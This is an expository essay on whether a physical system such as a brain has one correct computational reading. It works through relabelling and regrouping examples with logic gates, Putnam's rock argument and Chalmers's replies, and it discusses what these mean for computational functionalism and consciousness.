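# Whether a Brain Has One Correct Computational Reading, and Whether a Mind Can Interpret Itself

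## What does it mean to say that a brain computes?

Neuroscientists often describe the brain as an organ that computes. The senses deliver signals, cells encode them in electrical and chemical activity, and further cells transform that activity according to rules, much as a calculator turns key presses into a sum. Physiologists reported in 1966 that certain cells in the cat's retina add up signals from the light receptors around them, and in 1994 that cells in the monkey's visual cortex sum the responses of cells one stage nearer the eye. In 1999 the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that most of his colleagues accepted "the brain computes" as a truism. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, cite all three sources and add that researchers still disagree about what the truism means. What must be true of a piece of tissue for it to add, rather than merely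 do something that scientists find convenient to describe as addition?

Suppose two observers, Ruth and Omar, have a complete physical record of one person's brain over one minute, including every molecule, voltage and spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron affects other cells). Ruth concludes that a certain patch of cortex added two quantities, while Omar concludes that it multiplied them. Neither has misread a voltage, and both predict the brain's next state equally well because they use the same physics. They disagree only about which numbers the voltages stand for, which the record does not include. A slide rule can also be described in both ways, since it adds lengths but people used it to multiply for some three centuries.

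Perhaps some further fact makes Ruth right and Omar wrong. If not, the patch is a case of computational indeterminacy, in which several incompatible descriptions of one physical system are equally justified.

### Vehicles, readings and implementation

A pocket calculator has the same ingredients, and nobody disputes what it computes. When someone presses 2, plus, 3 and equals, the display shows 5. Inside, four wires might carry each digit, each at a high or low voltage. The wires for 2 are at low, low, high, low, and the wires for 3 are at low, low, high, high. A moment later the output wires settle at low, high, low, high, the pattern for 5. Philosophers call a physical state like this a vehicle when it carries a step of a computation. In a brain, the vehicles would be membrane voltages, firing patterns or chemical concentrations.

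Addition is an abstract object, a rule that pairs any two numbers with their sum. It has no voltage and takes no time. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and other logicians worked out exactly which rules a step-by-step procedure can follow, and their theorems would be true even if nobody had ever built a machine.

To say that the calculator adds, we need a reading, which is a mapping from physical states to abstract states or values under which the system counts as computing something. The usual reading takes high as 1 and low as 0, and gives the four wires the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, so low, high, low, high is 4 + 1, or 5. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed the simplest theory of physical computation based on such mappings. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* presents it, a system performs a computation if some reading *f* meets one condition.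 For every step in the computation from an abstract state *s*₁ to an abstract state *s*₂, whenever the system is in a physical state that *f* maps onto *s*₁, it goes into a physical state that *f* maps onto *s*₂. The calculator meets this condition for addition because, whatever two digits the input wires represent under the usual reading, the output wires then represent their sum.

Every reading groups voltages and assigns a value to each group. Voltage varies continuously, but the computation uses only 0 and 1, so the engineer has to count a whole range of voltages as "high". An engineer could change the assigned values without changing the hardware. Ruth and Omar disagree because they assign different numbers to the same groups of voltages.

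A physical system implements an abstract computation when it really carries that computation out, but philosophers disagree about what "really" requires. On Putnam's simple account, the system only needs to have a suitable reading, while most philosophers since have wanted something stricter. They also distinguish implementation from simulation. A meteorologist can run a program that reproduces the course of a hurricane, but nobody concludes that the hurricane was running the program. Likewise, a perfect computer model of a brain would not by itself show that the brain computes.

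People settle which reading of the calculator is correct. Its manufacturer printed digits on the keys and designed the display to show digits, and users accept that interpretation. A brain has no manufacturer, so if one reading of it is correct, something else must make it so. Philosophers have proposed the brain's causal organisation, its evolutionary history, its interactions with the body and the world, and what its states represent.

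### The function and its subject matter

A state's content is what it represents, which in the calculator can mean both a number and the things being counted. The voltage pattern low, low, high, low represents the number 2. It may also represent two apples when a shopkeeper counts stock, or two pounds when she counts the money in the till. The voltages and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so which function a system computes is a separate question from what its values are about.

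Egan bases her account of cognitive science on keeping these questions separate (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book). On her view, to say that a neural system adds is to map its physical states, such as populations of firing neurons, onto addends and sums. She calls these numbers its mathematical contents. In her other examples, early visual processing takes in light intensities across an image and outputs their rate of change, which helps an animal find the edges of things, and the system that controls reaching subtracts one vector from another. The mathematics alone doesn't determine what the vectors are about. To decide that, a scientist has to look at the animal's surroundings and see what its inner states correlate with, and even then there may be a choice. One state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, with food and with small dark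 moving things, and Egan thinks scientists may pick whichever description suits what they want to explain.

Ruth and Omar disagree about which function the patch computes, and that dispute can persist even if they agree about the outside world. If they had agreed that the patch was adding, and argued only over whether the sum concerned brightness or distance, they could have checked what the person's eyes were pointing at. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, observe that published examples of a system with two interpretations nearly always concern this formal kind of disagreement, in which the rival interpretations assign different numbers, sets or truth values and don't mention things in the world, such as apples or money.

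The questions of function and subject matter are not completely separate. Adding and multiplying differ, in the scene, only because the states stand for different numbers, so a question about the function already involves some mathematical content. Some philosophers think it involves richer content too. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that a device computes only if some of its physical magnitudes represent things in a target domain, such as the creature's surroundings. On his view a device can implement several abstract structures at once, and what its states represent determines which of them it computes. If he is right, an investigator cannot settle the function before the subject matter. Egan leans the other way. She treats even the numbers as a modeller's convenience and sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors".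 Both views keep the two questions distinct, but Egan and Shagrir disagree about whether answering the one about subject matter helps to answer the one about function.

### Why the reading matters for consciousness

For much of neuroscience, having two good readings may not be a problem. A scientist who wants to explain how an animal reaches for food can use whichever description explains it. Fresco and colleagues even suggest that brains could benefit from having several computations available in one structure, because that structure could then serve several tasks.

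This question matters more for computational functionalism, the view that having a mind, including conscious experience, consists in carrying out the right computation. A common slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. The view goes further than the claim that computations in the brain explain behaviour. A scientist can accept that claim and still hold that experience depends on something else, such as the chemistry of living cells. For a computational functionalist, the chemistry matters only as a way of carrying out the computation, and silicon that carried out the same computation would have the same mind.

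Most of the argument concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for a system to be in it, as there is when a person has a toothache but presumably not when an X-ray machine takes an image. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, Euan McLean argues that computational functionalists who want to explain experience must claim that running the right program is necessary and sufficient for it, and that the program fixes every aspect of it. He includes the second claim because a program that left some features of the experience open would be only one ingredient of it.

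If the computation fixes the experience, and the physics leaves open which computation the brain carries out, then a complete physical record leaves open which experience the person is having. But the person with the toothache seems to be having a definite experience, however Ruth and Omar read the record. McLean takes this as a reason to reject computational functionalism, since he thinks that computation, unlike experience, belongs to our description of a system. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) similarly calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" and denies that it is an intrinsic physical process.

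The scene alone is not enough for the argument. Whether one patch of cortex added or multiplied may make no difference to what anything feels like, and a functionalist can say that only certain large features of the computation count. The critic therefore has to produce rival readings that differ in those features, which is harder than producing just any rival readings. The argument also requires experience to be a definite matter. A commenter on McLean's earlier post, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, pointed out that someone must solve the problem of choosing a mapping only if they think both that consciousness is well defined independently of any frame of reference and that it depends on what a system computes. Illusionists, who think that phenomenal consciousness as philosophers describe it does not exist, can accept that computation is relative to a reading without giving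 up their view.

### A strong claim and a modest one

Critics of computational functionalism sometimes make the much stronger claim that every object computes everything, which philosophers call unlimited pancomputationalism. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued for versions of it. If it were true, a bucket of water would be running whatever program the brain runs, and calling the brain a computer would convey nothing about it. Many philosophers have tried to avoid that result.

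The modest claim is that a system that computes may have no single correct reading. Fresco and colleagues defend it for logic gates, single neurons and brain regions, though they allow exceptions because some functions stay the same however one swaps the values. They reject the strong claim. They think a scientist who picks out the physical quantities that matter in a system is proposing a testable hypothesis, and cannot choose the quantities just to make the system compute whatever the scientist likes. One can therefore accept the modest claim and still deny that buckets compute.

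The usual replies to the strong claim do not work against the modest one. Putnam's critics require a genuine implementation to have the right counterfactual structure, meaning that the system would also have gone through the right steps if its inputs or states had been different. Many also require each state to cause the next. A mapping made up afterward to fit one stretch of a bucket's history meets neither condition. Ruth's and Omar's readings meet both, because each is right about what the patch would have done with other inputs, and the same causes are at work under either. Papayannopoulos and colleagues make a similar point about a small electrical device with several defensible groupings, all of which satisfy the extra conditions that David Chalmers, a leading defender of the causal account, places on implementation. Chalmers accepts this result and is not alarmed that some systems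 perform more than one computation.

Other philosophers hope to refute both claims at once. In *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini require that a physical state carry exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it maps onto. They expect this to rule out both the arbitrary groupings behind the strong claim and the groupings behind indeterminacy. The condition is effective as a test of groupings, but it seems less effective against Omar, who keeps Ruth's groups and changes only the numbers attached to them. Each voltage carries as much information about his multiplication as it does about her addition.

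The number of computational readings that survive matters a good deal to whether the brain is a computer in any interesting sense, since having two is very different from having infinitely many. It matters less for consciousness, because even two are a problem for functionalism if they imply different experiences.

### A reader inside

So far we have considered only outside interpreters, which may be the mistake. A calculator needs people to interpret it because it understands nothing. But a brain belongs to someone who does understand, and who can apparently tell a toothache from the taste of coffee without consulting any record of her own voltages. If her mind interprets itself, she has already settled the question Ruth and Omar are arguing about.

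Saying that a brain "reads itself" can mean that it finds out what its states mean. In that case the states already had a meaning, and we still have to explain what gave it to them. It can also mean that the brain gives its states their meaning by interpreting them, and so creates the fact that outside observers were unable to find. This second view faces an old difficulty, because whatever does the interpreting inside the brain also consists of physical states, which would seem to need interpreting too.

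## How can one device compute two different functions at once?

Ruth and Omar's patch of cortex is imaginary, and nobody has a complete record of a real one, but the same disagreement can arise over a device simple enough to describe in full. Jochen Szangolies, a physicist who writes about the mind, proposed a closed box with four switches and three lamps on its front. Each setting of the switches always lights the same lamps. An investigator trying to learn what the box computes is like someone who finds a pocket calculator but has never seen Arabic numerals. By pressing keys and watching the display, that person could learn everything the calculator does without learning that the mark "3" stands for three.

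The switches have sixteen possible settings, so the investigator can try them all. The table gives six of them, with the numbers that three different readings assign.

| Switches | Lamps | Up and lit as 1 | Down and dark as 1 | Up and lit as 1, digits read right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down down, down down | dark dark dark | 0, 0 → 0 | 3, 3 → 7 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| down down, down up | dark dark lit | 0, 1 → 1 | 3, 2 → 6 | 0, 2 → 4 |
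| down up, down up | dark lit dark | 1, 1 → 2 | 2, 2 → 5 | 2, 2 → 2 |
| up down, down up | dark lit lit | 2, 1 → 3 | 1, 2 → 4 | 1, 2 → 6 |
| up down, up down | lit dark dark | 2, 2 → 4 | 1, 1 → 3 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| up up, up up | lit lit dark | 3, 3 → 6 | 0, 0 → 1 | 3, 3 → 3 |

Suppose the investigator treats each pair of switches as a two-digit binary number, with up as 1 and down as 0, and the lamps as a three-digit binary number, with lit as 1. The two switches in a pair are worth 2 and 1, and the lamps are worth 4, 2 and 1. In the fourth row, up down is 2, down up is 1, and dark lit lit is 3. The lamps also show the sum in the other fifteen settings, so the box adds.

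Now suppose she counts down and dark as 1 instead. The fourth row becomes 1, 2 and 4, and the box now computes *x* + *y* + 1 instead of *x* + *y*. Swapping the digits turns a number *n* on a pair of switches into 3 − *n*, and a number *n* on the lamps into 7 − *n*. If the pairs now stand for *x* and *y*, they stood for 3 − *x* and 3 − *y* under the old reading, and the lamps showed their sum, 6 − *x* − *y*. The same lamps now stand for 7 − (6 − *x* − *y*), which is *x* + *y* + 1.

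She could also still count up and lit as 1 but read the digits from right to left, making the leftmost switch or lamp worth the least. The fourth row is then 1, 2 and 6. The resulting function has no familiar name, but it is as definite as addition, because every pair of inputs has exactly one output. This reading order is also reasonable, since computer engineers have built machines that store the most significant part of a number first and others that store it last.

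Addition is the simplest of the three functions, which may be a good reason for an investigator to prefer that description, but it doesn't show that the other descriptions of the box are wrong. Simplicity also doesn't always favor one description over another, as with Ruth's addition and Omar's multiplication. Suppose that Ruth takes three voltages to stand for 1, 2 and 3, and records 1 + 2 = 3. Omar can let each voltage stand for 2 raised to the power of Ruth's number, so he gets 2, 4 and 8, and records 2 × 4 = 8. His scheme works for every sum she could record, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

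Fresco and colleagues consider the objection that Ruth has the better claim because voltages physically accumulate, with 1 volt and 2 volts making 3 volts. They reply that this confuses the accumulation of voltages with the addition of numbers. Voltages accumulate whatever anyone takes them to stand for. To treat this as arithmetic, an investigator has to pair voltages with numbers, and the volt scale is only one way of pairing them.

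### Swapping true and false

The best-known example uses a logic gate, one of the small circuits used to build computers. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The digits can also stand for true and false, which makes the gates compute logical "and" and "or". Fresco and colleagues describe a gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

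| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High as 1 | Low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This device is an AND gate if high counts as 1 and an OR gate if low counts as 1. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950, long before philosophers took an interest in it. Logicians call AND and OR duals because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the table for one produces the table for the other.

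Fresco and colleagues allow an exception for self-dual functions, which stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. A NOT gate, for example, still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 after the swap. A circuit made entirely of self-dual parts is also self-dual, so swapping its labels never yields a rival function. But self-dual functions are rare. Of the sixteen possible rules for a gate with two inputs, only four are self-dual, and each depends on only one of the inputs. Of the roughly 4.3 billion rules for five inputs, 65,536 are self-dual, or one in 65,536. The proportion shrinks as inputs are added because a self-dual rule must give opposite outputs for opposite patterns of inputs, so only half of its outputs can be chosen freely.

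Fresco and colleagues use this result against the suggestion that only small and uninteresting devices are indeterminate. A neuron may have thousands of inputs, so if the brain were a network of on-off units, a function picked at random for a group of them would almost certainly differ from its dual. But evolution doesn't pick functions at random, and some plausible ones are self-dual. For example, a cell that fires when at least two of its three inputs fire computes the majority function, which stays the same after swapping on and off. A cell that fires only when all three inputs fire computes AND, which the swap turns into OR. Indeterminacy would therefore be common among arbitrary circuits, and Fresco and colleagues claim only that this shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks the brain's circuits are different.

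### Moving the line between 0 and 1

In all the cases so far, the investigators agree about which physical states to treat as the same, but they can disagree about that too. Shagrir gives the example of a gate that responds to three bands of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), middling (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. To read the device as an ordinary gate with two values, an investigator must group the middling voltages with either the low ones or the high ones.

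| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only high as 1 | Middling and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middling | middling | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middling | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middling | high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middling | middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middling | low | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
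| low | high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Counting only high voltages as 1 gives an AND gate, because the output is 1 only in the top row. Counting middling and high voltages as 1 gives an OR gate, because the output is 0 only in the bottom row. Both investigators take the higher voltages for 1 and the lower ones for 0, so neither has swapped the two labels, but they draw the line between 0 and 1 in different places. Each groups neighbouring voltages and applies the same rule to inputs and outputs, as engineers do when they count a range of voltages as "high".

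Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that philosophers had been treating two phenomena as one. In relabelling, which they call interpretative indeterminacy, investigators group the physical states the same way but assign different values to the groups. The box with the lamps, the two-band gate and the patch of cortex are cases of this. In grouping, which they call functional indeterminacy, investigators group the physical states differently before anyone assigns a value.

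A gate described by Papayannopoulos and colleagues shows that regrouping is more than relabelling. Shagrir's gate leaves this less clear because its two readings are AND and OR, which relabelling can also exchange. The output of the second gate is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and middling otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middling and high both count as 1, it computes OR. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns OR into AND, never into XOR, so relabelling cannot turn one of these readings into the other. This matters for the reply that only the structure common to all readings counts, because relabelling preserves the pattern of abstract states, while regrouping can replace it with a different one.

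A device may be open to relabelling, to regrouping, to both or to neither. If an ordinary gate's voltages fall into two clear bands, its physics singles out one grouping, but a user can still treat it as AND or as OR. A three-band device might instead yield self-dual functions under each grouping, so that swapping labels would change nothing. Papayannopoulos and colleagues also describe a device that allows both moves, in which the output voltage is the product of the two input voltages. If an investigator sorts its voltages into two groups, above and below half a volt, it behaves as an AND gate, or as an OR gate if she swaps the labels. If she distinguishes the voltages finely, it multiplies, or adds if she lets each voltage stand for the logarithm of its size.

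Two investigators can agree on which function a device computes and still disagree about which step it is carrying out at a given moment. Shagrir describes another three-band gate whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when at least one is low, and middling otherwise. This gate computes AND whether an investigator groups the middling voltages with the low ones, as 0, or with the high ones, as 1. But when both inputs are middling, the first grouping makes the event a case of 0 and 0 giving 0, and the second makes it a case of 1 and 1 giving 1. If a mental state depends on which step of a computation is under way, agreeing on the function would not be enough to identify the mental state.

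### From single gates to whole circuits

Combining many gates into a large circuit constrains the parts but need not remove the ambiguity, as a small adding circuit shows. The philosopher Ned Block described a standard way to add two binary digits by sending both to an AND gate and an XOR gate. The AND gate gives the left-hand digit of the answer and the XOR gate gives the right-hand digit, so 1 plus 1 gives 10, which is binary for 2.

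Shagrir builds this circuit out of three-band gates, using his AND/OR gate for the left-hand digit and the XOR/OR gate for the right. If both inputs are high, the left-hand gate gives a high output and the right-hand gate a middling one. If only high counts as 1, the answer is 10, which is correct. If middling and high both count as 1, the answer is 11, and the circuit is two OR gates whose outputs always match, so it doesn't add. Each description covers every possible combination of inputs and applies one rule for 0 and 1 throughout.

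The construction works for circuits of any size. Shagrir argues that for any computation a network of gates can carry out, an engineer could build a device that carries out both that computation and another with as many gates and as much memory. Such a device might be expensive and pointless, but the laws of nature permit it. He doesn't say that every object is like this, and he thinks many devices may carry out only one computation of their own degree of complexity. His claim is therefore much weaker than the claim that a rock or a wall runs any program you like. The construction proves that being complex and fully wired up does not guarantee a unique reading, but it doesn't show that the brain contains such circuits, so whether the brain has a unique reading is a separate, empirical question.

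Relabelling needs limits as well. If an investigator could choose any labels, she could take a trivial device, work out the answers to a very hard problem herself, and assign them to its outputs. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that, without a restriction on labels, simple systems would count as solving problems that no computer can solve. They don't try to say what the restriction should be. The readings of the lamp box are very different from this example, because each uses one short rule that the investigator can state before any lamp lights up, and the box itself gets from inputs to outputs.

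Critics of computational functionalism draw on both kinds of choice. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that describing a physical system as a computer depends on how one individuates its states (grouping), how one maps them onto something abstract (labelling) and where one draws the system's boundaries, and that the physical facts alone settle none of these. Fresco and colleagues take up a difficulty about boundaries that the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised in 1978. When a change in temperature alters what a circuit does, someone has to decide whether the change is an input to the computation or interference with it. Everyone can agree that the lamp box has four switches, but even the number of inputs to a brain may be open to dispute.

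The physical facts can sometimes settle how to group a device's voltages. If a gate's voltages always fall into two narrow bands with nothing between them, as a shop-bought gate's do, a grouping that cuts through the middle of a band ignores a real gap. But the physical facts don't determine which band counts as 1, so relabelling is the harder problem, at least for devices with clearly separated states.

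### Both functions, or no fact about which?

Philosophers who agree about every row of these tables describe the result differently. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there may be no fact about which of several functions a device computes. Yet they write that a sealed device that fits both Ruth's and Omar's readings both adds and multiplies. The two statements are compatible if a device can compute several functions at once, since there is then no single function that it computes. Shagrir, who thinks representation determines what a device computes, would say that the device implements both functions but typically computes only one.

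Fresco and colleagues also describe how a brain might use these extra functions. Suppose a patch of tissue sums two signals. If the cells that feed it convert two quantities into their logarithms, and the cells that receive its output undo the conversion, the patch's summing serves to multiply the quantities. Fresco and colleagues think a neuron in the locust works this way. If other cells fed the same patch unconverted quantities and used its output directly, the patch would simply add them. In their phrase, the surrounding mechanisms "tap off" one function or the other. Some event might switch between the two sets of surrounding mechanisms, or both might be active at once.

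They call the proposal that this happens throughout the brain the Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis, and they present it as speculation, without empirical evidence. They do cite neuroscientists who hold that one brain structure can perform several functions, depending on the areas it interacts with. Such findings are encouraging but don't support the hypothesis, because a structure can serve two tasks while doing the same computation in both, as the shopkeeper's calculator does the same addition for apples and for pounds. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to find one structure that works as an adder in one task and as a multiplier in another.

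The proposal also seems to offer a way to settle what a circuit computes, by looking at what the neighbouring cells do with its output. But as Fresco and colleagues recognise, if the neighbours also compute, an investigator can reinterpret them too. She may then be able to establish only a relative claim, that the circuit multiplies if its neighbours take logarithms. The reinterpretation may end where the neighbours do something other than compute, such as move a muscle.

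### What a user settles

This can seem artificial, because people normally know what their devices are for. If the owner of the lamp box uses it for sums, one might say that it adds and that the other readings don't matter.

Shagrir accepts much of this. He imagines that he and a friend each use a machine for addition, and that only his can also be read as a pair of OR gates. As long as both people are adding, he counts the machines as computing the same thing. If he then uses his machine for a task that depends on the OR reading, he no longer does, although nobody has altered the machine.

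Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives a more physical example, in which the same gate helps to control an arm in two set-ups. The gate's output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. The inputs come from sensors on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface. If the sensors send a high voltage when pressed, a high output means that there is pressure on at least one side, and the gate's contribution to the movement is an OR. If they instead send a low voltage when pressed, a low output means that there is pressure on both sides, and the gate's contribution is an AND. The gate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from something outside it.

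The engineer who builds such an arm chooses the sensors, so her intentions settle what the gate computes, just as the intentions of a pocket calculator's maker and users settle what it computes. The objection therefore succeeds for artefacts but not for brains, because with a brain, as Dennett wrote, there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult".

A person doesn't operate her visual cortex as she operates a calculator, by entering numbers and inspecting the voltages that come out, so she isn't her brain's user in the same sense. And if her thinking is itself a computation in her brain, her purposes are among the states that need a correct reading, so they can't supply that reading.

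## Can any object be read as running any program?

Each reading of the lamp box is a short rule that fits everything the box does. If rules can be any length, however contrived, an investigator may be able to read a program into an ordinary object such as a wall. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules must be "isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar", meaning that it matches the running program step for step. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

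Searle's argument that a wall can be read as running a program starts from a doctrine that functionalists like, that the same program can run on many different materials. Things other than voltages can stand for 0s and 1s, and Ned Block had described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought this freedom should worry functionalists. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. A computer, on the textbook definition, needs only states that somebody can label with 0s and 1s, and somebody can label the states of any object that way.

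Searle didn't explain how to read the wall as running Wordstar. Two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam had published a method that works on any ordinary object, such as a rock.

### Putnam's recipe

Putnam's theorem concerns finite automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. A simple traffic light is one, since it goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Putnam began with automata that take no input, so nothing outside the machine affects the order of its states.

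An object's maximal state is its complete physical condition, down to the last particle. Putnam's proof relies on the assumption that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because gravity and radiation from some natural clock keep altering it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof in detail before attacking it, and he accepts this assumption for the sake of argument.

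Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock can be read as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, going through ABABABA in seven steps. Group s₁ contains every maximal state the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ contains those of the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No maximal state falls into two groups, since the rock never repeats one. The rock counts as being in A whenever it is in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it is in s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

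| Minute beginning | Rock | Read as the two-state automaton | Read as a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | green |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | amber |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | red |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | green |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | amber |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | red |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | green |

The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA. The proof has to assume that the rock never repeats a maximal state, because if it had returned at 12:05 to its maximal state of 12:00, that one state would have had to count as both A and B. The last column combines the same seven groups differently, and anyone can add columns for other automata. An interpreter who needs a thousand steps can divide the seven minutes into a thousand intervals.

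If running the right automaton is enough for having a mind, and a rock runs every automaton, then the rock has a mind. Putnam, whom Bishop and Nasuto credit with first putting the theory of mind into computational terms, concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for studying the mind.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is only a list drawn up afterwards, not a real state of the rock. To use this objection, a functionalist who thinks that having a mind is an objective matter would need an objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones, and Chalmers doubts that anyone can supply one that works.

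### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects to how the argument treats the link between one state and the next. He argues that a system implements an automaton in which A leads to B only if the system would go into B whenever it was in A, however it got there. It isn't enough that B followed A each time A came up between 12:00 and 12:07.

The rock fails this test even for the steps it took. If somebody had moved it into the sunshine at 12:03, its maximal states after that would have been in none of the seven groups, so the rock would have been in neither A nor B. Putnam did try to show that each state causes the next. He argued that a being who knew the rock's state in one minute, the laws of nature and every outside influence on the rock could work out its state in the next. Chalmers answers that this being is using illegitimate information, since the outside influences during the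 second minute are part of what it is supposed to predict.

The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the automaton didn't enter. An automaton's table might include the steps from C to D and from D to E even though a particular run visits only A and B. Similarly, in the minute when a writer types one sentence, her word processor doesn't delete a paragraph or print a page, but it would have done either if she had pressed the right keys. A pattern in a wall that matches that minute of typing doesn't match what the program would have done with other input. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam found a trace of the automaton in the rock, meaning the states it goes through on one run, but not the automaton itself. A videotape of a person's life also goes through a sequence of states, but nobody believes the tape is thinking.

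### A clock, a dial and a notebook

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. He supposes that the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, as radioactive decay might. A dial is a part that can be in many positions and stays in whichever one it is put, as marks on the surface might.

With the dial in position 1, the successive clock states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial in position 2, they stand for C, D, E and whatever follows. The clock is reliable, so moving the rock into the sunshine no longer matters. If the dial had been in position 2, the rock would have gone from C to D to E as the table prescribes. This meets every condition Chalmers has set so far, so he accepts that any object with a clock and a dial, which most objects probably have, implements every automaton without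 input.

He thinks this discredits automata without input as models of a mind, but not functionalism. Such an automaton can only go through one sequence of states, perhaps ending in a loop, and a clock can do that. A person's next state depends on what happens to her as well as on her present state, so a model of a person needs input, which makes more than one sequence possible.

Putnam's second theorem covers automata with input and output. He claimed that any object with the right outward responses implements any automaton that has those responses. This result is weaker, since a rock lacks most of the required responses. But it would still be bad for functionalism, because it would reduce functionalism to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers illustrates the flaw in Putnam's claim with two machines. One prints 0 whatever number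 a user types. The other tests whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. Although the machines respond identically, only the second tests for primes.

Putnam's construction again covers only the inputs the machine actually receives, and Chalmers again repairs it. He gives the lazy machine a notebook in which it writes down every input. Each possible history of inputs then leaves the machine in a different physical state, so an interpreter can match that state with whatever state the prime-tester would have reached after the same history. A dial covers the states that no history reaches, so every conditional is true. By this definition the lazy machine with its notebook and dial implements the prime-tester, a result that Chalmers calls counterintuitive. He adds that two people who behave alike would also have to be mentally alike if each carried a video camera to record inputs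 and a dial in a pocket.

### States with parts

The trick works because each state of these automata is a single label without parts, so an interpreter can attach it to any physical state. To block this, Chalmers proposes a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Its rules fix how each component's next value depends on the current values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules prescribe, for every combination of component values.

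The notebook fails when a machine's components are in states from different histories. Suppose a machine has three components, each with a notebook recording the inputs. The first is in the state it would have after one history, and the other two are in the states they would have after a different one. Under the automaton's rules, the first component's next value depends on the current values of the other two. But its notebook contains nothing about those values, so it changes as if all three had the same history, and nearly always takes the wrong value.

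In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers calculates how demanding this is. An automaton with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each state must lead to the correct one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all these requirements is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so Chalmers sees no reason to think that Searle's wall does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes a related point about a rock that somebody has mapped onto the states of a mind. If an experimenter changes one variable in the mind, the others respond lawfully, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that change unless the rock's physical organisation happens to update the same variables.

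A loophole remains if each component keeps a record of the full records of all the components, including its own. Every combination would then leave a distinct trace for the interpreter to label. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers points out that such a machine would soon be larger than the known universe, so we will never find one. He admits that his definition still wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests adding a clause, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism must underlie each rule, but leaves the details open.

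A recent result about artificial neural networks further challenges the requirement of separate regions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a theorem by Sutter and colleagues and calls it a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a network often first translate the activity of its units into new coordinates, so that one variable of the algorithm may correspond to a mixture of many units. They then test the match by changing that variable in the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any translation is allowed, every network that performs a task and meets modest conditions on its size and layers implements every algorithm for that task, and also passes these intervention tests.

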